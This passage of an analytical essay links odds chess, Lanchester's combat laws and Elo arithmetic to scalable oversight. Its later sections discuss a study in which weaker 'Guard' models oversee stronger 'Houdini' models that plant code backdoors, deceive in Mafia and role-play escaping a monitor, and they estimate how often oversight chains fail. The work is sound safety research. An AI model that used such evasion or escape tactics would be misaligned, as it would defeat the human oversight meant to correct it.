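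Ratings are an imperfect guide to skill at odds chess. Kaufman mentioned a grandmaster rated about 2400 who scored half a point in 15 queen-odds games at 3+2, although the break-even point was supposedly 2350. Blass saw no reason to assume that the best player at normal chess would also be the best at receiving a queen in bullet, and thought someone rated 2600 might do better than Carlsen. A break-even point describes an average player with that rating, and individuals can be hundreds of points away from it.

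Kaufman is the main operator of the bots and the main analyst of their results. By his own account, he writes their opening books, tunes their settings, runs them at home and decides which new versions to use. He also calculates most of the published performance ratings. Before the Liang match, he wrote that an anonymous grandmaster had scored 4.5–5.5 at 20+5. Blass looked up the games and found that one of the losses was at 3+2 and that the other nine games, played at 15+5, were split 4.5–4.5. Kaufman accepted the correction. The error was small, though it made Leela look better. Lichess keeps the games, so anyone can check such claims. Independent news coverage also reports the scores of the Navara, Liang and Benjamin matches.

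Draws affect the figures more than any of these errors. The half point understates what the extra material was worth when a player who is still well ahead accepts a repetition, and it understates Leela's strength when Leela allows a repetition against someone it would probably have beaten. Leela's performance rating at rook odds in Jerusalem would have been 2223 if humans had won all eight of the drawn games, and 2452 if Leela had won them all. Those are extremes, but the range between them is as wide as the one from chance, and more games under the same conditions wouldn't narrow it.

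## Numbers against effectiveness: Lanchester's laws

Odds chess has one player on each side, but a contest between people, or weaker AI systems, and a more capable AI might involve very different numbers on the two sides. Military theorists have studied fights between forces of unequal size for more than a century. The English engineer Frederick Lanchester published his equations in a 1916 book on aircraft in war, and the Russian officer Mikhail Osipov reached similar ones independently at about the same time.

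Lanchester's laws predict the winner of a fight from the number of units on each side and the effectiveness of each unit, meaning how fast it puts enemy units out of action. The two laws, a square law and a linear law, give different weight to numbers.

### The square law

Let A and B be the numbers of units the two sides have left, and let a and b be the effectiveness of each unit on side A and side B. Every unit can see and fire at any enemy unit, and it moves on to a new target when the old one is gone. Each side then loses units at a rate that depends only on how many enemies are shooting and how well they shoot:

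dA/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −aA

The winner depends on the sign of aA² − bB². This quantity stays constant throughout the fight because its rate of change, 2aA × (−bB) − 2bB × (−aA), is zero. If the quantity is positive, side B runs out of units first, and if it is negative, side A does.

A side's strength is therefore the effectiveness of its units multiplied by the square of their number. A side outnumbered 2 to 1 needs units 4 times as effective for an even fight, and one outnumbered 3 to 1 needs units 9 times as effective. If side A wins, it has √(A² − (b/a)B²) units left, where A and B are the starting numbers.

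Numbers count twice because a larger force does more shooting and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. For example, 200 machine guns, each with 25 times the firepower of a rifle, are exactly even with 1,000 rifles. The machine guns have five times the total firepower, but five rifles can aim at each machine gun, so it lasts only a fifth as long as a rifle would and does the damage of 5 rifles instead of 25.

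The square law also implies that dividing a force weakens it. If two equally effective armies of 1,000 units meet all at once, they destroy each other. If one army instead arrives in two halves, the other has 866 units left after beating the first half and 707 after beating the second.

### The linear law

The second law applies when soldiers can't see their targets and fire into an area where they believe the enemy to be. A shot is then more likely to hit something if more enemies are in the area, so losses depend on both sides' numbers:

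dA/dt = −bAB

dB/dt = −aAB

Now aA − bB stays constant, and a side's strength is its effectiveness times its numbers. A side outnumbered 2 to 1 needs units only twice as effective to match its opponent. Having more units still means more shooting, but it also gives the enemy more to hit, which cancels the second benefit of numbers.

One-to-one combat leads to the same law. In a narrow pass, the larger army can send forward only as many fighters as the smaller one has, and the rest wait their turn. The ratio of the two sides' losses stays the same no matter how many fighters are waiting.

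The table shows the survivors when 1,000 units fight 500 under each law.

| Effectiveness of the 500, compared with the 1,000 | Square law | Linear law |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 866 of the 1,000 survive | 500 of the 1,000 survive |
| 2 times | 707 of the 1,000 survive | Even fight |
| 3 times | 500 of the 1,000 survive | 167 of the 500 survive |
| 4 times | Even fight | 250 of the 500 survive |

If the smaller army's units are 3 times as effective as the larger army's, it loses under the square law but wins under the linear law. How the armies fight can therefore matter more than their numbers or effectiveness.

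Trading pieces in chess resembles the linear law with equally effective units, since each trade leaves the lead the same size. Under the square law, the larger side's lead grows as the two sides fight. In the first row of the table, the side with 1,000 units starts with a lead of 500 and ends with a lead of 866.

Some fights mix the two laws. In 1962 the American analyst Seymour Deitchman modelled an ambush, in which hidden attackers aim at visible soldiers who can only fire back into the area where the attackers are hiding. If 10 attackers ambush 100 soldiers, under the square law each attacker would have to hit enemies 100 times as fast as a soldier to match them. In Deitchman's model, 50 times as fast at the start is enough, because the attackers become harder to hit as their numbers fall. If each attacker starts out hitting enemies 100 times as fast, the attackers win with five survivors.

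A large force should therefore look for open ground and aimed fire, while a small force of better fighters should look for duels, cover or long range. The biologists Franks and Partridge argued in 1993 that ants have evolved both strategies. Army ants attack a nest all at once. Slave-making ants are usually outnumbered, and many species release chemicals that confuse the defenders and break the battle up into duels.

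### Tests against real battles

The best-known success for the square law is J. H. Engel's 1954 study of Iwo Jima, where about 73,000 American troops landed over six days in 1945 and fought 21,500 Japanese defenders. Engel added the landings to the equations, and the resulting curve closely followed the number of Americans still fighting each day. In the fitted equations, each defender was about five times as effective as each attacker, which is plausible for soldiers in tunnels and bunkers. Under the square law, the Americans needed about 2.3 times as many troops as the defenders, and they had 3.4 times as many.

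The test was less demanding than it looks because daily figures existed only for the American side, and Engel estimated both effectiveness values from the battle he was trying to explain. The square law can describe Iwo Jima with suitable values, but nobody could have used it to predict the losses.

In 2004, Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes tested Lanchester's laws against daily records from both sides of the battles of Kursk (1943) and the Ardennes (1944–45). None of the basic laws fitted particularly well, and none consistently fitted better than the others. When the effectiveness values were free to vary, quite different laws gave about the same result, which explains why earlier researchers had reached conflicting conclusions about the Ardennes.

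Combined data from the Battle of Britain, the air war between the United States and Japan, and the Korean War don't follow the square law, although it should suit air combat, since Lanchester wrote with aircraft in mind and fighter pilots aim at targets they can see. Massing aircraft brought no tactical advantage. These data and records of single engagements over Vietnam indicate that massing could even hurt one of the two sides. One possible reason is that a large formation is easier to find and gives the enemy more targets, while only some of its pilots get into a position to shoot.

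These results give little reason to trust either law as a forecast. They give somewhat more support to the general idea that numbers and quality can substitute for each other, but how much of one offsets the other has to be worked out for each kind of fight.

### What the equations leave out

In the basic equations, both sides fight until one has nobody left. Real units usually break, retreat or surrender much earlier, so morale can decide a battle in which neither side has lost most of its soldiers. The political scientist Joshua Epstein objected in 1985 that an army in these models can't withdraw to reduce its losses or give up ground to gain time. Commanders do both, and they also avoid fights they expect to lose.

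The simple equations account for terrain and surprise only through the effectiveness values, which they hold constant. But a force may be very effective for the first ten minutes of an ambush and much less so afterwards. Reinforcements are easier to include, because an analyst can add arriving troops to the equations, as Engel did. If the analyst calculates effectiveness from the battle's outcome, however, the value also reflects everything the model omits, and any result can seem to confirm the law.

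Epstein also complained that the square law has no diminishing returns. *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, an article from the US Army War College, notes that concentrating forces helps only until no more fit in the available space. Suppose 1,000 units attack 100, but only 200 of the attackers can shoot at once and the others replace them as they fall. If all 1,000 could shoot, the defenders would have to be 100 times as effective to hold them off. With room for only 200, the defenders need to be only 36 times as effective.

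The same article applies Lanchester's laws to drones alongside the salvo equations of Wayne Hughes, an American naval officer. Lanchester assumed continuous fire, whereas missiles and attack drones often arrive in a single wave that the defenders try to shoot down. If ten ships can each stop two missiles, a salvo of 20 does no damage. A salvo of 30 gets ten missiles through, enough to disable all ten ships if a single hit disables a ship. In this model, extra missiles have no effect until the salvo exceeds what the defenders can stop, but just above that threshold a small increase can decide the battle.

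### Cheap drones against better aircraft

The square law also supports a recent argument for cheap drones. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), Burdette and six colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, examined whether AI will favour quantity over quality in war. They recommend that the US military look for ways to use AI that take advantage of large numbers and deception. According to the summary reprinted by Homeland Security News Wire, the things they want the United States to explore include cheap uncrewed aircraft that don't need runways.

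An aircraft without a pilot saves the cost of an ejection seat, life support and pilot training, and an air force can store it for years like a missile. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* reports the RAND estimate that a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would cost 4.7 times less than a crewed Chinese J-20. In the past, a side that relied on numbers usually had to spend more in total than its opponent, but RAND suggests that AI could make the larger force cheaper.

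In 1945, the German Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, had a lethality advantage of about 9 to 1 over the propeller-driven American P-51D Mustang. RAND treats this as roughly the largest quality advantage a side can expect over a sophisticated opponent. Under the square law, three times as many aircraft would cancel that advantage, since 3² is 9.

In ScienceBlog's account of the numerical example, 300 excellent autonomous jets with a ninefold advantage meet 950 simpler drones. The jets' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500. The drones therefore win, destroying all 300 jets while losing about 646 drones and keeping about 304.

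ScienceBlog describes each jet as able to kill nine enemy aircraft for every one lost. Under the square law, that rate holds only while the two sides are equal in number. In this battle, the jets begin by shooting down about 2.8 drones for each jet lost, and the rate gets worse as the drones' numerical advantage grows. If the jets killed nine drones per loss regardless of the numbers on each side, the linear law would apply, and they would destroy all 950 drones while losing only about 106 jets.

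The case for quantity also depends on the choice of law. Under the square law, three times as many drones at 1/4.7 of the price cost about 64% as much as the force they match. The linear law requires nine times as many, at 1.9 times the cost. If strength grows as numbers raised to some power, a drone force of equal strength is cheaper only when that power is above about 1.4. The historical data on air combat give little reason to assume this. The case would be safer if each drone cost less than a ninth of the price of the unit it opposes, because the drone force would then be cheaper under either law.

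The comparison is rough because the price ratio is between a drone and a modern crewed fighter, while the lethality ratio is between two aircraft from the Second World War. According to Homeland Security News Wire, RAND's researchers call their assessment preliminary, expect a cost advantage for cheap systems only "for some applications", and think expensive systems will keep important roles. They also expect AI to help forces hide by coordinating decoys and false signals. If that works, fewer units will be able to aim at real targets, and the square law will fit less well.

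An earlier RAND analysis made a similar case with a larger gap in quality. *Geek of the week*, a post on an Australian defence institute's blog, The Strategist, describes how numbers overcame a 27-to-1 American advantage in aircraft quality in it. Offsetting that advantage takes 5.2 times as many aircraft under the square law and 27 times as many under the linear law. The post concludes that China doesn't have to match American quality if it can get close enough for numbers to make up the rest.

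### Turning a rating gap into numbers

The same arithmetic would give the number of weaker agents that equal one stronger agent if the ratio of their expected scores in the Elo formula measured their relative effectiveness. At a gap of 400 points, the stronger player's expected score is 10 times the weaker player's, so the linear law would require 10 weaker agents for each stronger one, and the square law would require √10, or about 3.2. In general, the linear law would give 10^(gap/400) and the square law 10^(gap/800).

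| Rating gap | Weaker agents needed for each stronger one, linear law | Square law |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 400 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 800 | 100 | 10 |
| 1,200 | 1,000 | 32 |
| 2,449 | 1.3 million | about 1,150 |

The last row is the gap between titotal and Stockfish. The conversion implies that he would need at least 1,150 times the resources to offset it, but at queen odds he won nine games out of ten with only 30% more material, so something in the conversion is wrong.

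This is partly because Stockfish plays well below its rating when it starts without a queen. But even an engine designed for odds can't give up a thousandth of the material its rating would suggest. The larger error is to treat the odds of winning a whole game as the effectiveness of a single unit. A chess game contains dozens of moves, and a player who is slightly better on each one builds up an advantage that makes the result very lopsided.

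A small advantage in each duel can add up to a large advantage in a battle. Suppose two armies of 100 fighters each meet in a series of duels. The loser of each duel drops out, the winner continues unharmed, and the first army to run out of fighters loses. If fighters from the better army have a 55% chance of winning each duel, their advantage is equivalent to an Elo gap of just 35 points. But their army wins the battle about 92% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of about 430 points.

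The other side needs about 122 fighters to match the better army. The better fighters win 55 duels for every 45 they lose, so under the linear law each is worth 1.22 ordinary fighters. The better army's 92% chance of winning the battle gives it odds of about 12 to 1, but this doesn't mean it is 12 times as effective or that the other side needs 1,200 fighters. The odds are that high because the battle repeats the same slightly unequal duel up to 199 times.

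An extra queen also helps the receiver more than a 30% advantage in material might suggest. The fight in Lanchester's equations ends when one army is gone, but a chess game ends at checkmate, usually with plenty of pieces still on the board. A lead of a queen is normally far more than a competent player needs to force checkmate, so the receiver mainly has to avoid losing that lead.

### Contest success functions

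Economists use a more general formula that makes room for chance. A contest success function gives each side's probability of winning from the effort or resources it puts in. Gordon Tullock introduced the standard version in 1980 to study companies competing for favours from government. If the two sides put in x and y, the first side wins with probability

x^r / (x^r + y^r)

The exponent r measures how decisive a difference in effort is. With r = 1, a side that puts in twice as much as its rival wins two thirds of the time. With r = 2 it wins 80% of the time, and with r = 10 it wins 99.9%. As r grows, the outcome approaches that of Lanchester's equations, where the stronger side always wins.

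The Elo formula is a special case of the same function. If a player's effort is 10^(rating/400) and r = 1, the function gives exactly the Elo expected score. Lanchester's laws fit in as well if x is a side's effectiveness multiplied by its numbers raised to the power m, with m = 1 for the linear law and m = 2 for the square law. The number of weaker agents needed to match each stronger one is then

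10^(gap / (400 × r × m))

The previous table in effect assumes that r = 1, so that one contest between two agents is no more decisive than one exchange between two units. In the battle of 100 duels, r is about 12. With that value, offsetting a gap of 2,449 points would take only about 3.1 times the numbers under the linear law and 1.8 times under the square law, instead of 1.3 million times and 1,150 times. These figures are illustrations, because r depends on the length of the contest. With ten fighters on each side, the same duels give an r of about 3.5.

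Chess results can give a rough value for r if we treat material as the effort. A handicap that cancels a rating gap must change the odds by the same factor as the gap, so r is the gap divided by the product of 400 and the logarithm of the material ratio. The table uses the rating values already given for several pairings and textbook piece values, which add up to 39 points for a full set.

| Players | Handicap | Material | Rating value | Implied r |
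|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average eight-year-olds | Knight | 39 to 36 | 50 | about 4 |
| 1100 and 900 | Knight | 39 to 36 | 200 | about 14 |
| 2400 and 1800 | Knight | 39 to 36 | 600 | about 43 |
| Leela and a 2600 player, slow games | Knight | 39 to 36 | 1,000 | about 72 |
| Leela and a 2400 player, slow games | Rook | 39 to 34 | 1,200 | about 50 |
| Stockfish and titotal | Queen | 39 to 30 | about 2,830 | about 62 |

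Most of the rating values are Kaufman's estimates, and the last comes from ten games by one amateur, so the exponents are very approximate. Using Kaufman's lower value for the rook would also raise its exponent. But no reasonable correction would bring the exponents for strong players down to 1 or 2. Among strong players, an 8% difference in material changes the odds of winning by a factor of several hundred.

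The exponent r also rises steeply with the skill of the players, as the rating value of a knight does, so no single contest success function can describe chess. The formula can predict how much extra material the weaker player needs only if r is known for that particular pair of players, and measuring r requires playing odds games.

The same difficulty arises outside chess. To learn what happens when two agents have unequal resources, researchers have to vary the resources, or at least know how the steps of the contest combine to produce its result. A huge rating gap in a long contest may come from a small advantage at each step, which modest extra numbers could offset. It could also come from an ability that the weaker agents lack entirely, in which case adding more of them might not help.

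### Many simple AIs against one advanced AI

In 2024 Gianluca Calcagni, an IT consultant with a degree in mathematics, proposed a game in which AI systems fight on behalf of hostile groups of people. The groups own resources worth different amounts of coins, and their AIs try to steal the other side's. Each attempt is a match whose outcome depends on the two AIs' Elo ratings. A resource can have "theft resistance", which lowers the attacker's rating. Everyone can see everything, and a group with no resources left is out.

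Calcagni compared N simple AIs with one advanced AI. Each turn, every simple AI has probability p of stealing one coin, and the advanced AI has probability q of stealing C coins. On average, the simple AIs steal N × p coins a turn and the advanced AI steals C × q. He concluded that either approach can win, depending on the circumstances, and that an intermediate approach may well be best.

Under the Elo formula, if the two kinds of AI attack each other and theft resistance is zero, q/p equals 10^(gap/400). The simple AIs then steal more on average if N is greater than C × 10^(gap/400). With a gap of 400 points, that takes more than 10 simple AIs if the advanced AI steals one coin at a time, and more than 1,000 if it steals 100. With a gap of 2,449 points, it takes more than 1.3 million simple AIs for each coin the advanced AI steals at a time.

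This is the linear law again, with C as an extra advantage for the stronger side. The large numbers are correct here because the ratings describe a single theft rather than a long contest of many thefts. The result still depends on C, and Calcagni had no data on how much more an advanced AI could take in one success. He found no clear winner because he left N, C and both ratings open.

His tactical argument was that a few advanced AIs could win early with one lucky strike that left their opponent unable to pay for its forces, while many simple AIs would produce steadier results. This is right for moderate gaps. If 1,000 simple AIs each have a 10% chance of stealing one coin per turn, they steal 100 coins a turn on average, and the total typically varies by about 9. An advanced AI with a 90% chance of stealing 111 coins has about the same average, but its total typically varies by about 33.

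At a gap of 2,449 points, however, the advanced AI almost never fails, so luck hardly affects its results. The simple AIs' results are steady only because Calcagni assumed that their successes are independent, but copies of one model are likely to share weaknesses. If the correlation between their results were just 0.1, the typical variation in the example would rise from about 9 coins to about 95. The lucky strike also depends on the cost of running the AIs, which Calcagni acknowledged his rules didn't include.

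He also added up the ratings of cooperating AIs, which isn't valid because the Elo scale's zero point is arbitrary. Four players rated 1100 would have a combined rating of 4400, giving them an expected score of more than 99% against Stockfish at 3549. If everyone's rating were 1,000 points lower, predictions for individual games wouldn't change, but the team would be rated 400 against Stockfish's 2549, and its expected score would fall to about 1 in 236,000.

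Calcagni suggested in a footnote that TrueSkill, a rating system Microsoft developed for online games, would suit the model better than Elo. TrueSkill usefully tracks how uncertain each rating is. But it also adds the skills of team members, and its zero is arbitrary too, so switching to it wouldn't solve the problem for teams of different sizes.

Elo ratings are logarithmic, so adding them multiplies the underlying strengths. To add the strengths of N equal agents, one has to convert each rating to 10^(rating/400), add the results and convert back:

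combined rating = individual rating + 400 × log10(N)

Under this formula, a team of ten agents is rated 400 points higher than a single agent, and a team of a hundred is rated 800 points higher. Four players rated 1100 make a team rated about 1341, which seems much more reasonable than 4400, the sum of their ratings. The formula agrees with the linear law and doesn't depend on where the rating scale puts its zero.

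The formula still assumes that the agents' efforts add up in full, but often they don't. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who chose their moves by voting. If the average voter had been rated 1500, the formula would have given the team a rating of about 3380, more than 500 points above Kasparov. The game was hard-fought, and strong young players advised the voters, but Kasparov won in 62 moves. One game is little evidence, and nobody knows the voters' average strength. But the voters could play only one move at a time, and thousands of them were examining the same few candidates. Extra people help much less with that kind of task than with one they can divide up, such as searching a large area or stealing coins from separate accounts.

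## A weaker AI overseeing a stronger one

In chess and in Lanchester's battles, both sides have the same task, but in oversight their tasks differ. One AI system tries to get something past a checker, and the checker, often a weaker system, tries to catch it. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the problem of supervising systems that may be better than their supervisors at the task.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treated oversight of a stronger AI by a weaker one as a rating problem. They called the overseer the Guard and the system trying to defeat oversight the Houdini. They wanted to estimate the chance that oversight fails, as American regulators do for other dangerous technologies. The regulators require fewer than one fatality per 100,000 flight hours for aircraft, and less than one damaged core per 10,000 years of operation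 for a nuclear reactor.

### Two ratings for each model

Engels and colleagues had every language model play each of their games as a Guard against every model as a Houdini. They used the win rates to fit two Elo ratings per model, one for each role. A model can be good in one role and poor in the other. The usual Elo formula gives the Guard's chance of winning from the difference between its rating as a Guard and its opponent's rating as a Houdini.

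These game ratings describe skill at a single game. To predict what happens as AI improves, one has to know how they depend on general ability. The researchers measured general ability by Chatbot Arena ratings, which come from a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. If g is a model's Arena rating, their curve has three parts:

- below a threshold g1, game rating = E1
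- between g1 and g2, game rating = E1 + α(g − g1)
- above g2, game rating = E2

Below g1, the model can't really play the game, and a little more general ability doesn't help. Between g1 and g2, skill at the game rises linearly with general ability. The slope α is the number of game points that each point of general ability adds, so with α = 0.5, a model rated 100 points higher in the Arena is 50 points better at the game. Above g2, the model plays as well as the game allows. For example, two perfect tic-tac-toe players always draw, even if one is much smarter than the other. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the linear middle section is a simplification.

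They first tried the curve on a game with a known solution. Two players take turns counting up from 1, saying one to four numbers each turn, and whoever says 21 wins. The first player can always win by saying only 1 and then ending each turn on 6, 11, 16 and 21. This works because, however many numbers the opponent says, the first player can say enough to make the two turns total five.

The researchers explained the rules to language models, asked each for a program that plays the game, and had the programs play each other. Game ratings were flat among the weakest models, rose with Arena ratings in the middle, and flattened again once models found the winning method. On the upper plateau, players who moved first had higher ratings than players who moved second, because the rules give the second player a handicap that extra ability can't remove.

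The counting game is a fairly easy test of the curve, because a solved game must have a ceiling and the upper plateau was almost certain to appear. Some of the weaker models also didn't fit the curve, which Engels and colleagues attribute to the Arena ratings. Those ratings are based on people's votes, which partly reflect how much they like a model's answers and may not match its ability to work out a strategy. The results support the general shape of the curve, but they don't show where the thresholds lie in a harder game or whether the middle section is straight there.

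### Four oversight games

Mafia is a party game about finding a liar. Five copies of the Guard played villagers and one Houdini secretly played the Mafia. Each night the Mafia eliminated a player, and each day the remaining players discussed who the Mafia might be and voted someone out. The villagers won if they voted out the Mafia, and the Mafia won if only one villager was left. Models with higher Arena ratings were better in both roles, but performance rose more steeply with rating for the Guard, so general ability improved detection more than deception.

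In Debate, two Houdinis argued for opposite answers to a question, and the Guard judged which answer was right. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the judges' ratings rose with general ability, while the debaters' ratings stayed flat. Better debaters don't necessarily make the judge's task harder, because the debater arguing for the true answer improves too. The pattern was similar on two other sets of questions, but on a fourth, BoolQ, both sets of ratings were mostly flat.

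In Backdoor Code, the Houdini tried to plant a hidden flaw in a working program, and the Guard reviewed the result. Guards began with the higher rating, and even the strongest Houdinis barely reached a 50% success rate against the weakest Guards. But the Houdini's rating rose more steeply with model strength, which would eventually cancel that lead. Stronger models did better as Houdinis only because they more often produced a flaw that worked. Their working flaws were no more likely to escape notice. The steeper slope therefore seems to reflect ordinary programming skill, and it should level off when nearly every attempt produces working code.

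The last game, Wargames, was a role-play set at a fictional AI company. One model played the Houdini, an AI trying to escape, and another played the Guard, its monitor. A third narrated the story and decided whether the escape had succeeded. Each pair of models played 50 times. The Guard's rating rose with general ability, and by more than the Houdini's. The paper describes the Houdini's rating as mostly constant, while the researchers' shorter LessWrong post, also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, says it rose, but with a less clean fit than the Guard's. Success also depends on what the narrator finds plausible, and Engels and colleagues warn that a model might be unable to carry out the plans it describes.

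### The Guard's head start

Oversight can be compared with odds chess by matching a Guard, the overseer, against a Houdini of the same general ability. If the Guard's game rating is A points higher, the rules give it a head start of A points. In Backdoor Code, for example, the Houdini must write a working backdoor and also hide it, while the Guard only has to notice that something is wrong. This head start and an extra knight in chess are both advantages that the weaker side has before the contest begins, and both can be measured by the rating gap they cancel.

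Suppose that each point of general ability adds one point to both game ratings. A Guard with a head start of 300 then breaks even against a Houdini rated 300 points above it. For other slopes, the Guard's lead in game rating is

lead = A − (Houdini's slope × general gap)

where A is the head start at the Guard's own level of ability. A negative lead means that the Houdini is the favourite.

If the slopes differ, A changes as AI improves. The next table gives the Guard's chance of winning in three invented games. The Guard has a 300-point head start at an Arena rating of 1200, and the Houdini is always 200 points more capable than the Guard.

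| Guard's and Houdini's general ratings | Both slopes 1 | Guard's slope 1, Houdini's 0.5 | Guard's slope 0.5, Houdini's 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1200 and 1400 | 64% | 76% | 64% |
| 1600 and 1800 | 64% | 91% | 36% |
| 2000 and 2200 | 64% | 97% | 15% |

If the Guard's and the Houdini's slopes are equal, the Guard's head start is worth the same at every level. If the Guard's slope is steeper, as in three of the four games, the head start gains value as both sides improve, much as a knight is worth more rating points to better players. If the Houdini's slope is steeper, the head start shrinks and eventually becomes a deficit. This is the case in Backdoor Code, so the Guards' good results there so far are a poor reason to be confident about later models.

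The best case for the overseer is a Houdini slope of zero. The Guard's chance then depends only on its own ability, not on the gap. Debate comes close to this. The LessWrong account concludes that designers should look for tasks where the overseer starts ahead and gains a lot from extra ability, while its opponent gains little.

If the curve for Houdinis flattens above some level of capability, a Guard that can handle a Houdini at that level can handle any Houdini above it. An AI far more capable than its overseer would then be no more dangerous in this game than a moderately more capable one. The curve for Guards is also flat below its lower threshold, and a Guard there first has to learn to play, like the children whom queen odds don't help.

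### Splitting the gap into steps

When the gap is too wide for one Guard, developers could try to cross it in stages. In nested scalable oversight, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Each Guard faces a smaller gap, but the chain fails if any step fails.

The simplest version has both slopes equal to 1. Let G be the general gap between the first Guard and the final Houdini, A the Guard's head start and n the number of equal steps. Each Houdini is G/n points more capable than its Guard, and the head start takes away A points, so each step has an effective gap of G/n − A. By the Elo formula, the chance that one step succeeds is 1 / (1 + 10^((G/n − A)/400)). If the steps are independent, the chance that all n succeed is

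(1 + 10^((G/n − A)/400))^(−n)

The table works this out for two cases. A negative effective gap means the Guard is the favourite.

| Steps | Effective gap, G = 800 and A = 400 | Each step | Whole chain | Effective gap, G = 400 and A = 0 | Each step | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 9% | 9% | 400 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 25% | 200 | 24% | 6% |
| 3 | −133 | 68% | 32% | 133 | 32% | 3% |
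| 4 | −200 | 76% | 33% | 100 | 36% | 2% |
| 5 | −240 | 80% | 33% | 80 | 39% | 1% |
| 10 | −320 | 86% | 23% | 40 | 44% | 0.03% |

In the first case, four steps are best, very slightly ahead of five. Going from one step to two replaces a contest the Guard nearly always loses with two even ones. After that, each further split improves the Guard's odds per step by less and adds another chance to fail. With a head start of 400 points, the Guard's chance of winning any single step never exceeds 91%, however many steps there are.

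In the second case, splitting the gap into smaller steps only lowers the Guard's overall chance of success. Without a head start, the Guard is more likely to lose than win each step, because the Houdini is always somewhat more capable. Smaller steps bring the odds closer to even, but over a long series of them the Guard is almost certain to lose at least once.

Both cases begin at 9% because the single Guard is 400 points behind in game rating in both. For a given head start, a larger gap in general ability makes oversight harder. Engels and colleagues report a result where a larger gap makes it easier because they hold the difference in game ratings fixed. If the general gap is 800 points and the Guard is still only 400 behind in the game, the rules must give it a 400-point head start, which a chain can use again at every step.

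A short calculation shows when two steps beat one. Write s for 10^(G/800) and a for 10^(−A/400). One step succeeds with probability 1/(1 + s²a) and two steps with probability 1/(1 + sa)². The second number is larger when

a < 1 − 2/s

At a gap of 800 points, a head start of 39 is enough to make two steps better than one. At 400 points, it takes a head start of 174. Below about 241 points, s is less than 2, so one step is better however large the head start.

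Engels and colleagues find that when the overseer has a very large head start, the best number of steps approaches G × ln(10)/400, where G is the gap in points. For a gap of 1,500 points this gives 8.6, or nine steps in practice. Dividing the gap helps a lot when the game strongly favours the overseer. With a head start of 1,000 points and the same gap, the success rate rises from about 5% with one step to about 93% with nine.

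Even 93% is far below the standards for aircraft and reactors. If the whole chain may fail only once in 10,000 attempts and the gap is 800 points, a single Guard would need a head start of about 2,400 points, and a chain of five would need about 2,040. The break-even head start that makes a chess game fair is far too small for overseeing a dangerous system.

The formula also assumes that the steps are independent. In that case, four steps that each succeed 76% of the time will all succeed 33% of the time. If one shared weakness decided all of them, they would succeed or fail together, and the chain would hold 76% of the time. A more worrying assumption is that a Houdini that loses its game can be fully trusted as the next Guard. Catching a model in one attempt doesn't make it loyal, and a model that behaves well during the check might not do so afterwards. A Guard's win therefore doesn't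 show that the next Guard is reliable, which the chain depends on.

### The estimates at a gap of 400 points

Engels and colleagues applied the nested calculation to their four games, using the fitted slopes and intercepts and the number of steps that worked best. They report how often oversight would succeed against a Houdini rated 400 Arena points above the starting Guard. The last column shows the rating lead that would give the Guard the same chance of success in a single game.

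| Game | Slopes | Estimated success | Equivalent lead for the Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Guard's rises, Houdini's flat | 51.7% | 12 |
| Mafia | Both rise, Guard's steeper | 13.5% | −323 |
| Backdoor Code | Both rise, Houdini's steeper | 10.0% | −382 |
| Wargames | Guard's rises, Houdini's mostly flat | 9.4% | −394 |

A game with slopes of 1 and no head start would give the overseer a 9.1% success rate. By these estimates, the overseer does little better than that in three of the four games. The rates fall further against stronger Houdinis and, according to the LessWrong account, drop quickly towards zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points.

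Debate's estimated success rate of 51.7% is little better than chance, because a judge who ignores the arguments and tosses a coin between the two opposing answers is right half the time. The estimate already uses the best number of steps, so a single judge can't do better in this calculation either. Because the debaters' line is flat, the success rate doesn't fall as they become more capable, but it stays close to the rate for guessing. For Debate to be useful at this gap, the starting judge would have to be good enough to follow the arguments.

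Guessing is also a useful baseline for the Mafia estimate of 13.5%. If the villagers drew lots to decide whom to vote out, they would win far more often, in 37.5% of games that begin with a day and 46.7% of those that begin with a night. A skilled liar can steer a discussion so that the villagers do worse than chance, but villagers who lost that often would do better to ignore the discussion and draw lots. Near-zero success in Debate at very wide gaps would be just as odd. The paper's curve has a floor for weak players, but these estimates extend the fitted lines without one.

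The lines also extend beyond the data. The models listed in the LessWrong account have Arena ratings from 1103 for Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, to 1377 for a version of OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o. That range spans only 274 points, so no Guard in the study faced a Houdini 400 points above it. This matters most for Backdoor Code, where the weakest Guards tested still won about half their games against the strongest Houdinis. The projected fall from there to 10% is entirely outside the tested range, and it assumes that the Houdini's slope continues, even though that slope may measure only whether the code works.

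Unequal slopes also make a single percentage for "a gap of 400" incomplete, because the Guard's head start then depends on its level. A 400-point gap between two weak models isn't the same contest as a 400-point gap between two strong ones. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, where the Guard's slope is steeper, the best number of steps increases with the gap. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best over a limited range, but after that the Houdinis have overtaken the Guards and one step is best again.

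A 400-point Arena gap means people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven. Arena points have no fixed relation to chess rating points, so the figures here can't be combined with the rating value of a knight or a rook.

Finally, the Houdinis were ordinary language models prompted to play the part, and neither they nor the Guards had been trained to beat the other. Odds chess suggests that such training could matter a great deal. Stockfish and Leela are close in normal strength, but the engine trained for odds games could give a rook to players rated 600 or 700 points higher than the other engine could. A Houdini trained for its role might be much stronger than its Arena rating suggests, and so might a Guard. We can't tell from the study which would gain more.

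### The control half-life

A success rate for one contest doesn't show how long oversight will last when the contest repeats. Suppose that oversight holds in each round with probability p, and that the rounds are independent. The chance that it has held through t rounds is p^t. The control half-life is the number of rounds after which this chance has fallen to one half:

half-life = ln(2) / (−ln(p))

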